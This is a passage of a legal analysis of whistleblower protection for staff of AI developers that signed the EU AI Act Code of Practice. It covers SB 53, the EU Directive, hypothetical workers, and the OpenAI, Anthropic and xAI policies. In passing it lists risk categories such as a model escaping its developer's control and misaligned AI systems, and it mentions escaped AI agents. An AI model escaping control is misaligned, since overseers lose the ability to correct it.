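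Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had supported a safety unit of 100 and an implementation team of 200 for the whole Act. They expected between 5 and 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, so a unit of 36 would have roughly two to seven people per provider. The unit is already busy with escaped AI agents and is unlikely to spend months establishing why a company dismissed one engineer unless her report points to a larger problem.

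## What can a worker do if a signatory punishes them for reporting?

A worker may be able to sue under employment law or her own contract, but not for breach of the Code. If a signatory dismisses an engineer for writing to the AI Office, the Code can at most help her prove such a claim. Whether she has one depends on where she works, whom she told and, in many places, whether the danger she reported involved a breach of the law.

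### Why workers can't enforce the Code

A company signs the Code by sending a form to the AI Office. Its workers are not parties to that form, and nothing in the Safety and Security chapter lets them enforce it. The records that signatories keep under Measure 10.1 of the European Commission's text are for the AI Office, and workers have no right to see them.

Some legal systems let a third party enforce a contract that others made for its benefit. A dismissed engineer might argue that the drafters wrote indicator 7 for people like her, but she would probably lose. Signing the Code looks more like making a declaration than a contract, because a company does it alone and can withdraw at any time. Under Recital (i), the objective is to control systemic risk, so a court could treat any benefit to workers as a side effect. Even if the court accepted her argument, it would still find that the company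 had promised a healthy risk culture, and that non-retaliation was only an example of one. These conclusions are fairly safe inferences, but no court is known to have decided the point.

She can also tell the AI Office what happened to her, but that would not get her job or her lost pay back.

### The company's own policy

A company's whistleblower policy is a more promising basis for a claim. If the policy says the company will not retaliate against anyone who informs a regulator, an employee can argue that this promise became a term of her employment contract. The argument is strongest when the contract refers to the policy and the policy makes a definite promise. Indicator 6 may help her, since a company that sends its policy to every worker each year can hardly claim she was not meant to rely on it. The argument is weakest when the policy states that it has no contractual force or that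 the company may change it at any time.

Most people in California work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. The state's Supreme Court accepted in *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988) that personnel policies can help show an implied promise limiting that power. But in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000) it noted that courts have mostly refused to let an implied promise override an at-will clause that the employee signed. An engineer with such a clause could reply that she claims only a right not to be dismissed for reporting. This argument is reasonable, but nobody appears to have tried it with an AI company's whistleblower policy.

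A worker could use the Code as evidence. Suppose a signatory's policy forbids "retaliation" without defining it, and the company gives an engineer a bad review after she writes to the AI Office. Indicator 7 lists negative evaluations as a form of retaliation, so she could argue that a signatory must have understood the word that way. The company would answer that it signed a list of examples without accepting each one as a rule. A judge could use the Code to interpret the policy or to doubt the company's explanation, but would still need a policy or statute to apply.

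The records that signatories keep for the AI Office might be more useful in court than the Code's wording. In a Californian lawsuit, the engineer's lawyers could demand them through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. A staff survey showing that people on her team feared retaliation would help her case. Courts in much of continental Europe order less disclosure, so a claimant there would depend more on documents she already has.

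### Confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality agreement can keep people quiet even if the company never goes to court. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Someone with less money saved might well have signed.

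For reports that the Directive covers, European law overrides confidentiality clauses and waivers of rights. Article 24 of the Directive expressly extends this to agreements to arbitrate future disputes, so an employer can't use an arbitration clause to take away a worker's rights under the Directive.

Protection under American law is patchier. California's SB 53, discussed below, bars AI developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting to certain recipients, but it does not clearly cover a contract that stops an employee from writing to a European regulator. Federal trade-secret law grants immunity for confidential disclosures made to federal, state or local officials, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention foreign officials. An engineer in San Francisco therefore runs much less risk by showing her evidence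 to her own lawyer than by sending it to a regulator in Brussels.

If she did send it and her employer sued, the lawsuit would count as retaliation under indicator 7. She could cite the indicator in court and argue that the company should not enforce a confidentiality clause in a way it had publicly accepted was wrong. She would be unwise to rely on this argument as her whole defence.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not mention arbitration either. An engineer who has agreed to arbitrate employment disputes may have to bring much of her case in private, where her colleagues will not hear about it. The federal bills that Sayidali and colleagues discuss would bar such agreements.

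### What California's SB 53 protects

Many of the signatories' most specialised staff work in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so a signatory can have duties under Article 55 without having any under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. That count relied on companies' disclosures about their training, and models have grown since, so the law probably covers more companies now.

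California already had a general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects employees in every industry, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. This affects how workers present their concerns, as a lawsuit against xAI, which has signed the Safety and Security chapter, shows. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Devin Kim alleges that his supervisor dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. He is suing under Californian law, the source of a worker's enforceable rights. He claims in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Kim was presumably worried about the danger itself, but his case under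 the general statute is stronger if he describes it as lawbreaking. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and no court has ruled on his allegations.

SB 53 adds protection for reports of danger, but only those made by "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risks. A research engineer who finds a dangerous capability while working on something else might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. Neither statute covers contractors, although one who works full-time for a single company for a long time might persuade a court that she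 is really an employee.

The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of the listed ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
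- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

The Code's definition of systemic risk is broader than the set of risks SB 53 covers. Signatories must always assess harmful manipulation, which is missing from California's list, and cyber offence, which California includes only when the model acts without meaningful oversight. If criminals directed a model to attack hospitals, the risk could be systemic under the Code but fall outside SB 53, however many people it threatened. SB 53's numerical threshold is also hard for a whistleblower to apply, because someone who has seen one alarming test can rarely tell whether 40 people or 400 might die.

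All employees, covered or not, can rely on section 1102.5 to report violations of SB 53 itself. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large ones, with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who tells the state's Attorney General that her company skipped an evaluation required by its framework is therefore reporting a violation of law, and she doesn't have to estimate how many deaths the lapse could cause.

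SB 53's duty to comply with the framework may also give the Code's non-retaliation commitment some legal force in California. If a large developer publishes one document as both its Framework under the Code and its framework under SB 53, and that document bans retaliation, then retaliating would arguably violate SB 53. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General can sue for it, and the company could say it included the ban solely to satisfy the Code. The case for liability is inferred from the statute's wording, and a cautious company can avoid the risk by leaving the ban out.

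### Remedies, notices and channels

SB 53 makes it easier to prove retaliation. A covered employee has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that her report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This matters because employers usually have another explanation. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and SB 53's rule on proof might not help in a case like hers, because concerns about child safety do not obviously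 involve a catastrophic risk.

A court can also order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. It must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The prospect of paying damages to a highly paid engineer is likely to worry a company more than the fine.

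Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can either display a notice at work at all times and give new and remote staff an equivalent, or send a written notice every year and have each employee acknowledge it. Indicator 6 of the Code also involves an annual notice, but about the company's own policy. A company could send one message for both purposes if it explained the Californian rights as well as the policy.

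Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whoever files a report gets a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses every quarter, except for any officer or director the report accuses. Luskin (2025) criticized the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomed the secure channel and the notices.

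An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if her employer works out who she is and punishes her. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying to identify employees who use the channel.

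### Does a report to the AI Office count in the United States?

SB 53 almost certainly does not protect a worker who reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The law protects covered employees who inform the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not define "federal authority", but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes even members of Congress. A court is unlikely to extend it to an EU body.

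Section 1102.5 is less clear because it refers to "a government or law enforcement agency" without saying whose government. The bigger obstacle is that the violation must be of American law, so an infringement of the AI Act would not be enough by itself. An engineer would have a better argument if the same facts broke both laws, for instance if her employer had hidden an incident from both California and the AI Office. She could then argue that she had disclosed a violation of Californian law to a government agency in Brussels. No known decision settles this.

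According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's statute covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if only one person is at risk. An engineer in New York who reports a lawful but dangerous release is therefore better protected than one in San Francisco. But the statute describes the public bodies that may receive reports as federal, state and local, so a report to the AI Office alone probably falls outside it too.

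Congress may close part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither proposal had become law by August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote. Either would make California's 50-person threshold much less important. The final wording would determine whether reports to a foreign regulator were protected.

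According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, some American workers who report to the AI Office may also qualify for protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. They have to follow the SEC's own procedure, and they do not lose that protection by writing to the AI Office. For example, an engineer whose employer told investors that a model had passed safety tests it had failed should ask a lawyer about this protection before she contacts anyone.

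### Four workers

The table assumes that each person works for a signatory on a local contract and spoke up after 2 August 2026, when the Directive began to cover the AI Act. US law may protect the engineer in San Francisco, but none of the others.

| Worker | Directive | US law | The Code's promise | How settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher in Dublin tells the AI Office about an unreported serious incident | Protects her | None | Covers her | Mostly settled; one doubt about Irish wording |
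| An engineer in San Francisco tells the AI Office about a grave risk that breaks no law | None | Probably none for this report | Covers her, and is the only protection for this report | Inference from clear wording |
| A contractor in Paris goes to a newspaper | Protects him if he meets the conditions for going public | None | Covers him only if "publishing" includes the press | Conditions settled; the Code's meaning is open |
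| An employee in Munich complains only to a manager | Protects her if the complaint counts as an internal report | None | No express protection | Open under the Directive; clear under the Code |

The researcher in Dublin has the strongest case. Failing to report a serious incident infringes Article 55 of the AI Act, and Irish law specifically covers people who take such information to an EU body. Section 7B of the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014) requires her to have had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within the scope of the Directive.

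Her employer's best reply would rely on the same Act's definition of a "breach". The Department of Public Expenditure & Reform's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), in an unofficial consolidated version from 2022, defines the term by reference to the EU laws in the Directive's Annex, which do not include the AI Act. The researcher could answer that Article 87 of the AI Act brings her report within the Directive, that the Commission had publicly confirmed this, as Pingen reported, and that Irish courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as possible. She should win that argument. She could also give the information to her employer or to a designated Irish authority under separate provisions of the Act. The Code's promise covers her too, but it adds little that she can use in court.

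The Code matters most for the engineer in San Francisco. Suppose her company lawfully releases a model that could give expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and she writes to the AI Office because she thinks the model's safeguards are far too weak. The Directive doesn't protect her because EU law doesn't govern her employment, and SB 53 doesn't cover reports to the AI Office. Indicator 7 describes her situation exactly, but she can't sue to enforce it.

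She would be much safer if she first sent the same warning to the Attorney General or her manager. If she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic, SB 53 protects that warning, and the company would have to prove that it dismissed her for an independent reason. It might cite her unauthorised letter to Brussels. It is unclear whether a court would accept this reason as "legitimate", but the Code could be important evidence, because a company that has signed a text treating dismissal for such a letter as retaliation would struggle to present the letter as misconduct.

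The Directive covers the contractor in Paris because it protects self-employed people and counts the early termination of a contract for services as retaliation. His protection for going to a newspaper is less certain. The Directive should protect him if he first told the AI Office about a skipped evaluation and got no appropriate response in time. If he went straight to the journalist, he would need one of the exceptions in Article 15. Article 25 lets France protect whistleblowers more generously than the Directive requires, and French whistleblower law also covers threats to the general interest that break no rule.

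The contractor might also invoke freedom of expression. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man who had given a journalist confidential tax documents from his employer, an accounting firm. The court weighed the public interest in the documents against the harm the disclosure caused, so the contractor could not be sure of the result. If all of these arguments failed, only the Code would protect him, and only on the wider reading of "publishing". SB 53 would not protect a contractor who did the same in San Francisco, because it covers neither contractors nor disclosures to the press.

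The employee in Munich took what probably seemed the least risky step, but her position is uncertain. The Directive protects internal reports, but under German law they go to a reporting office that the company designates, so a conversation with a line manager may not count. Whether or not she is a whistleblower, ordinary German employment law requires her employer to have a legally recognised reason to dismiss her once she has worked there for six months, if the business has more than ten employees. That helps less if the company keeps her in her job but gives her poor reviews.

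In California, both statutes expressly protect complaints to a person with authority over the employee, so Kim can sue over warnings he gave inside xAI. The Munich employee can improve her position by repeating her complaint in writing to the designated office, but she would then have to link any later harm to that second report. Indicator 7 does not cover purely internal complaints, and a German labour court could not award her anything on the ground that the company fell short on indicators 2 and 5.

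## What have the signatories done to carry out the promise?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblower policies that deal specifically with AI safety. Neither company presents its policy as implementing Measure 8.3, and both policies are based more on Californian law or the company's own safety rules than on the Code. Outside assessors have found less to evaluate at Google, xAI and Mistral AI, and the best-known public ratings do not cover Microsoft and Amazon.

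All seven companies have signed the Code, though xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. The taskforce could help by agreeing on a shared interpretation of Measure 8.3, because each company now decides for itself what a healthy risk culture requires.

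### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few weeks before the first draft of the Code (OpenAI, 2024). The three-page policy dealt mainly with misconduct. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it for giving few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a whistleblower sued.

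On 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI (2026) replaced its earlier policy with a 13-page version. The new policy refers to SB 53 by its formal name and links to the text of the law. An appendix for the EU cites the Whistleblower Directive, but the policy mentions neither the AI Act nor the Code.

The policy covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if no one has broken a law. Its examples include failures to follow the company's Preparedness Framework (its own policy on severe risks), gaps in launch processes and weak safeguards against known misuse. An engineer who thinks the board has lawfully accepted too much risk could therefore use the policy. She needs only a reasonable belief that her concern "needs to be further addressed" and doesn't have to establish that the risk is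 systemic, so on this point OpenAI promises more than indicator 7 describes.

OpenAI's policy also covers employees, agents, interns, the extended workforce and anyone else who provides services to the company, so an outside tester working for OpenAI should qualify. The main text does not mention former employees, and the EU appendix covers them only where European whistleblower law requires it. An engineer who leaves OpenAI in San Francisco and then writes to the AI Office would come within indicator 7, but the policy might no longer apply to her.

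### Writing to Brussels under OpenAI's policy

OpenAI tells its personnel that they are always free to report concerns to an outside authority without notifying the company first, and that it will protect them from retaliation if they do so in good faith. The authorities it names are American and include the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and California's Attorney General. It also includes, more broadly, other national, federal, state or local agencies and government bodies that enforce laws or may receive reports.

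The AI Office is not on the list, and as an EU body it is not clearly a "national, federal, state or local" agency. But the word "include" introduces the list, so it is not exhaustive, and the AI Office enforces a law that applies to OpenAI. OpenAI would have a weak case if it argued that an engineer in San Francisco who reported to the AI Office had gone to the wrong kind of authority.

The EU appendix is clearer because it allows reports to "competent national or EU authorities". It applies in member states with 50 or more employees, presumably OpenAI employees. Someone in a smaller national office would have to rely on the main text and the Directive, whose ban on retaliation has no size limit.

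It is less clear what the engineer in San Francisco may send than whom she may tell. The policy counts taking documents outside OpenAI's IT system as theft "unless protected by law". When announcing the new policy, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. A researcher in Dublin can point to the Directive for legal protection, but the engineer probably has no such law to cover a report to Brussels. On a strict reading, she may describe her concerns to the AI Office but may not include the test results that prompted them.

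If OpenAI sued her over the attachment, she could argue that a report the policy expressly allows must count as a protected disclosure. That reading makes better sense of the policy as a whole. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating in the policy that people may give confidential evidence to the AI Office.

OpenAI's policy also treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct, though its EU appendix explains when the Directive may protect public disclosure. Outside the EU, the policy therefore matches the narrower reading of "publishing" in indicator 7. If the wider reading is right and the Code's example covers disclosures to the press, the policy conflicts with that example.

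### What OpenAI counts as retaliation

OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action taken because someone used their rights under the policy, or meant to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples cover three of the five forms in the Code:

- dismissal, including an attempt at it
- demotion, along with a reduction in responsibilities
- a hostile work environment, in the shape of harassment or deliberate isolation

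OpenAI's definition of retaliation doesn't include legal action among its examples, though "any adverse action" is broad enough to cover it. The main difference is that the Code lists negative evaluations as a form of retaliation, while OpenAI's definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employer needs some exclusion, since otherwise it could never give a bad review to anyone who had raised a concern. But a manager who wants to punish someone will naturally describe the punishment as performance management, and the word "honest" seems to qualify only the feedback. To match the Code, OpenAI could have excluded only reviews that it would have given even if the employee hadn't raised a concern.

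### How OpenAI handles a report

OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024 so that people can report concerns anonymously. The company says it cannot identify them from the line's metadata and can send them questions without learning who they are. Its Compliance team runs the line and tracks each concern.

OpenAI has one procedure for reports it classifies as misconduct and another for those it classifies as AI safety concerns. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally provides an update within 30 days. It may contact the person who made the report again 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases to ask about retaliation. OpenAI says the procedure for safety concerns is not a formal investigation. Compliance and relevant experts check whether the right people have made the decision, or are making it, with enough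 information. They may then close the matter or pass it to senior leadership, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

This distinction matters to the people Measure 8.3 covers. An engineer who reports a colleague's expenses fraud can expect news within a month, but if she reports that a model's safeguards are inadequate, OpenAI undertakes to tell her when the review has ended and sets no deadline for ending it. The difference is defensible because people often disagree in good faith about how much risk is acceptable, and an investigator can't settle that as he might settle who approved an invoice. But this doesn't explain why she should also wait longer for an acknowledgement of a safety report.

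The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy and then checked the new policy against AIWI's recommendations. It used Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems, the Directive, and data from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Legal and governance specialists contributed to and reviewed the analysis. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) found that the company had at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

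AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. It welcomed the separate category for AI safety, the stronger role for Compliance, and the new deadlines, although the deadlines appear only in OpenAI's procedure for misconduct. The remaining gaps it listed included the lack of binding language to make the ban on retaliation enforceable, the lack of an appeal, and uncertainty about how independent Compliance is from the legal department and management. AIWI was assessing the written policy, and noted that OpenAI might already do some of the missing things in practice.

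One of the gaps concerns indicator 6. AIWI found no commitment in the policy to give employees the annual notice of their rights that it understands SB 53 to require. Nor does OpenAI commit there to telling employees about the policy each year. OpenAI meets half of the indicator by publishing the policy, which makes it readily available. The other half depends on internal messages that outsiders don't see.

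### OpenAI's Framework and its account of July 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's main public document about the Safety and Security chapter. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. It covers risk tiers, safeguards, security, incidents, outside experts and the allocation of responsibility. For EU purposes, it makes the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing systemic risk. It contains nothing about Measure 8.3, risk culture, whistleblowing or retaliation.

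Despite this omission, OpenAI may be complying with the Code, because the published document is a summary and the full Framework that the AI Office receives may describe risk culture in more detail. But the summary is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and since it contains no ban on retaliation, California's Attorney General has no such ban to enforce. Nor can anyone outside the company and the AI Office tell whether OpenAI's promise not to retaliate falls under Measure 1.2, under which signatories implement what is in their Frameworks.

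The summary relies on staff in one place, where it lists "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, users' complaints and the press. It does not refer to the Raising Concerns Policy there, though a reference would have fitted. The policy, in turn, does not mention the Irish board among the bodies to which Compliance may send a serious concern.

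OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) is the company's own account of how its practices fit the EU's rules. It was published on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. It describes OpenAI's testing before release, its published reports on new models, its network of outside testers and its two frameworks, and presents them as support for the Code. It also covers cybersecurity and the labelling of AI-generated content, but does not mention whistleblowing.

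A short article for the public can't cover every measure, so the omission is weak evidence about what OpenAI does. It is better evidence about what the company thinks European readers and regulators want to hear about. OpenAI had a detailed whistleblower policy, which AIWI had called the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, and the article could have cited it in one sentence. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI regards the policy as an employment matter and does not connect it with the Code.

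### Anthropic's partial policy

Anthropic published a whistleblower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected failures to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Other misconduct, including most violations of law, fell under policies that Anthropic had not made public, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though it appeared to AIWI that research partners and evaluation organisations could also use the reporting channel.

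AIWI described Anthropic as the first company to publish its whistleblower policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. This is partly fair, because California's SB 53 does not require companies to publish these policies. But SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later and obliges large developers to provide an anonymous channel, and AIWI had been campaigning for publication since July. Anthropic also published its SB 53 compliance framework that month. It had said months earlier that it intended to sign the Code, so the timing suggests that it was responding to SB 53 more than to the Code.

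The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* repeats the main promises. The company promises to accept anonymous reports, investigate them promptly, correct what it can substantiate and protect the people who made them from retaliation. Staff can choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive outside the reporting line of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also receives quarterly updates on all reports of potential noncompliance, substantiated or not.

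These provisions correspond to indicator 5, on active channels and appropriate follow-up, and are more specific than anything in the Code, but they are less specific about retaliation. The RSP's provision on reports does not list dismissal, lawsuits or bad reviews, so an employee would have to argue about what "retaliation" means. It also does not mention reports to outside authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic said in a survey response that its whistleblower policy protects external reporting.

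Every version of the Code left out non-disparagement obligations, but Anthropic also promises not to impose them on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage those people from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause will not prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Because the promise covers concerns raised publicly, it is broader than indicator 7 on its narrower reading. However, it covers only non-disparagement terms, so an employee who gave confidential test results to a newspaper could still face a claim for breach of confidence.

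Under the RSP, Anthropic also undertakes to share unredacted versions of its risk reports with at least 200 employees, which helps them find out what there is to object to. It notes that they will be able to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review could cover the reporting process, but it would not assess whether particular decisions were right.

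### Which risks can Anthropic's staff report?

Anthropic's public channel for anonymous reports is tied to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers fewer risks than the Code. The company's Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, lists the RSP's current thresholds as chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which the Code requires signatories to assess, appear in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

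Suppose an engineer believes that Anthropic has ignored evidence that a model could help criminals attack hospitals. The Code treats cyber offence as a systemic risk, but Anthropic's conduct may not violate the RSP. The hub mentions two other routes, an emergency system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services and a general forum for safety suggestions, but describes only the RSP channel as anonymous. SB 53 would require an anonymous channel for some of these dangers, so Anthropic may well have a broader one under an unpublished policy. An employee can check that policy, but a former employee or outside tester may not be able to.

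The Code may not bind Anthropic to its promise to protect people who report, because that promise is in the RSP, which Anthropic described as voluntary. In December 2025 the company introduced a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The company then listed the risks covered as cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 the hub also listed harmful manipulation, which the Code requires companies to cover but California does not, so Anthropic has probably adapted this document for Europe. If it is Anthropic's Framework under the Code, Measure 1.2 commits the company to what it contains. That would include the promise in the RSP only if the Framework repeated or incorporated it.

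Anthropic's summaries of the compliance framework mention risk assessment, safeguards, model security and incident response. They do not mention whistleblowing, though a summary may leave out a short provision. The hub, Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's July account, connects its whistleblowing section to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and an industry alliance, but not to the EU's Code.

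Anthropic has argued for a stronger rule than the one it signed. In the same December announcement, it proposed that US federal law explicitly prohibit developers from punishing employees who raise concerns about breaches of the developer's framework. This would give workers a protection the Code does not, but it would not cover reports of dangers that the framework allows.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

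Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, these three signatories are large, long-established companies in which AI developers are a minority of the staff. All have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against employees who report misconduct, and all have enough staff in Europe that the Directive requires them to have internal reporting channels. They had these arrangements, or were legally required to, before the Code existed.

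General codes of conduct usually protect reports of a breach of law or company policy, which can leave a gap for AI risks that are neither. If a company has published a safety framework, an engineer can report a skipped evaluation as a breach of policy, but a risk that the framework permits is harder to report that way. The same difficulty arises under the Directive, and indicator 7 was one way to address it. A company could solve the problem as OpenAI did, by making AI safety a separate category of report.

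Assessors differ on how open Google has been about its whistleblower policy. In December 2025, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, cited Google's transparency about the policy as an example of progress, according to Fortune (2025). That same month, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, among the developers that had published none of their policies or only fragments, and it repeated in January that Google DeepMind had yet to publish. They could both be right, since Tegmark was praising an improvement, while AIWI wanted the full document, including how the company handles reports and whom it protects.

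AIWI's campaign page cites an older evaluation of the whistleblower systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three. The evaluation covered companies from many industries and was not about AI safety, so it is weak evidence of how Google treats someone who reports a dangerous model. It does suggest that a company can have a large compliance department and still have a poor whistleblower system.

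METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon among twelve companies that had published policies on the risks of their most advanced models as of December 2025. Several of the twelve published theirs after promising to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. These policies are the natural place to look for a company's Framework under the Code, but a policy may predate the Code or serve another purpose, as Anthropic's RSP does. Publishing one is therefore not evidence that a company has acted on Measure 8.3.

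There is almost no outside assessment of whistleblowing at Microsoft or Amazon to compare with the companies' own statements. AIWI's campaign rates six developers but leaves both out. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also left them out of the November 2025 edition of its index, which compared the risk governance of eight companies with the Code's measures. Both companies are large sellers of other developers' models, which may explain why assessors have paid less attention to the models the two companies develop.

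### xAI and Mistral AI

xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in July 2025 that it had a whistleblower policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". It again reported a non-public policy in the Future of Life Institute's November survey, and AIWI still counted it as unpublished in January 2026.

xAI's reason for not publishing its policy is weak. OpenAI's policy also applies mainly to people who work for the company, and publishing it has let former staff, job applicants and lawyers read it. If xAI's policy protects only employees, it falls short of indicator 7, which covers contractors and outside testers. xAI can still match indicator 6 without publishing the policy if its workers can read it and get a notice every year, but the survey answer doesn't show whether they do.

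xAI published a risk management framework on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the duties for model providers began to apply. As a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter alone, it has fewer promises to carry out than the others, so one might expect more attention to each. Devin Kim's allegation that the company dismissed him over safety warnings, which it has yet to answer in any judgment, makes the missing policy more important. If the policy were public, readers could compare his account of what happened with what xAI had told its staff would happen.

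Mistral AI is the only one of the seven with its headquarters in the EU. French law therefore gives most of its staff stronger protection than the Code does, and requires a company of its size to have an internal reporting channel. But in December 2025, AIWI listed it among the companies that had published only fragments of their whistleblower policies or nothing at all. It was also missing that month from METR's list of companies with a published safety policy.

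Mistral may have both documents without having published them. A signatory must give its Framework to the AI Office but has to publish a summary only where necessary. French law requires a company to tell its workers about its whistleblowing channel, but it can do so internally. Mistral would still have little to lose by publishing its policy, which must already meet the Directive's minimum. A strong French policy would also be useful to compare with the policies of Mistral's American competitors.

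Smaller signatories matter less here because most of them probably have no model with systemic risk. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is the only other signatory on METR's list.

### How outsiders have scored the companies

The earliest assessment is a baseline and did not test compliance. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, for passages that matched each measure in the safety part of the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

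This result supports the drafters' claim that much of the Code described things companies already did. It is less useful as evidence about whistleblowing, because a majority across 16 commitments can hide a gap in any one of them, and a matching passage shows only that a company has written something relevant. The comparison also used the third draft's whistleblowing provisions, which had changed in the final Code by the time the paper was published on 11 July 2025. Repeating the comparison with the final text would show whether companies have changed their documents since signing.

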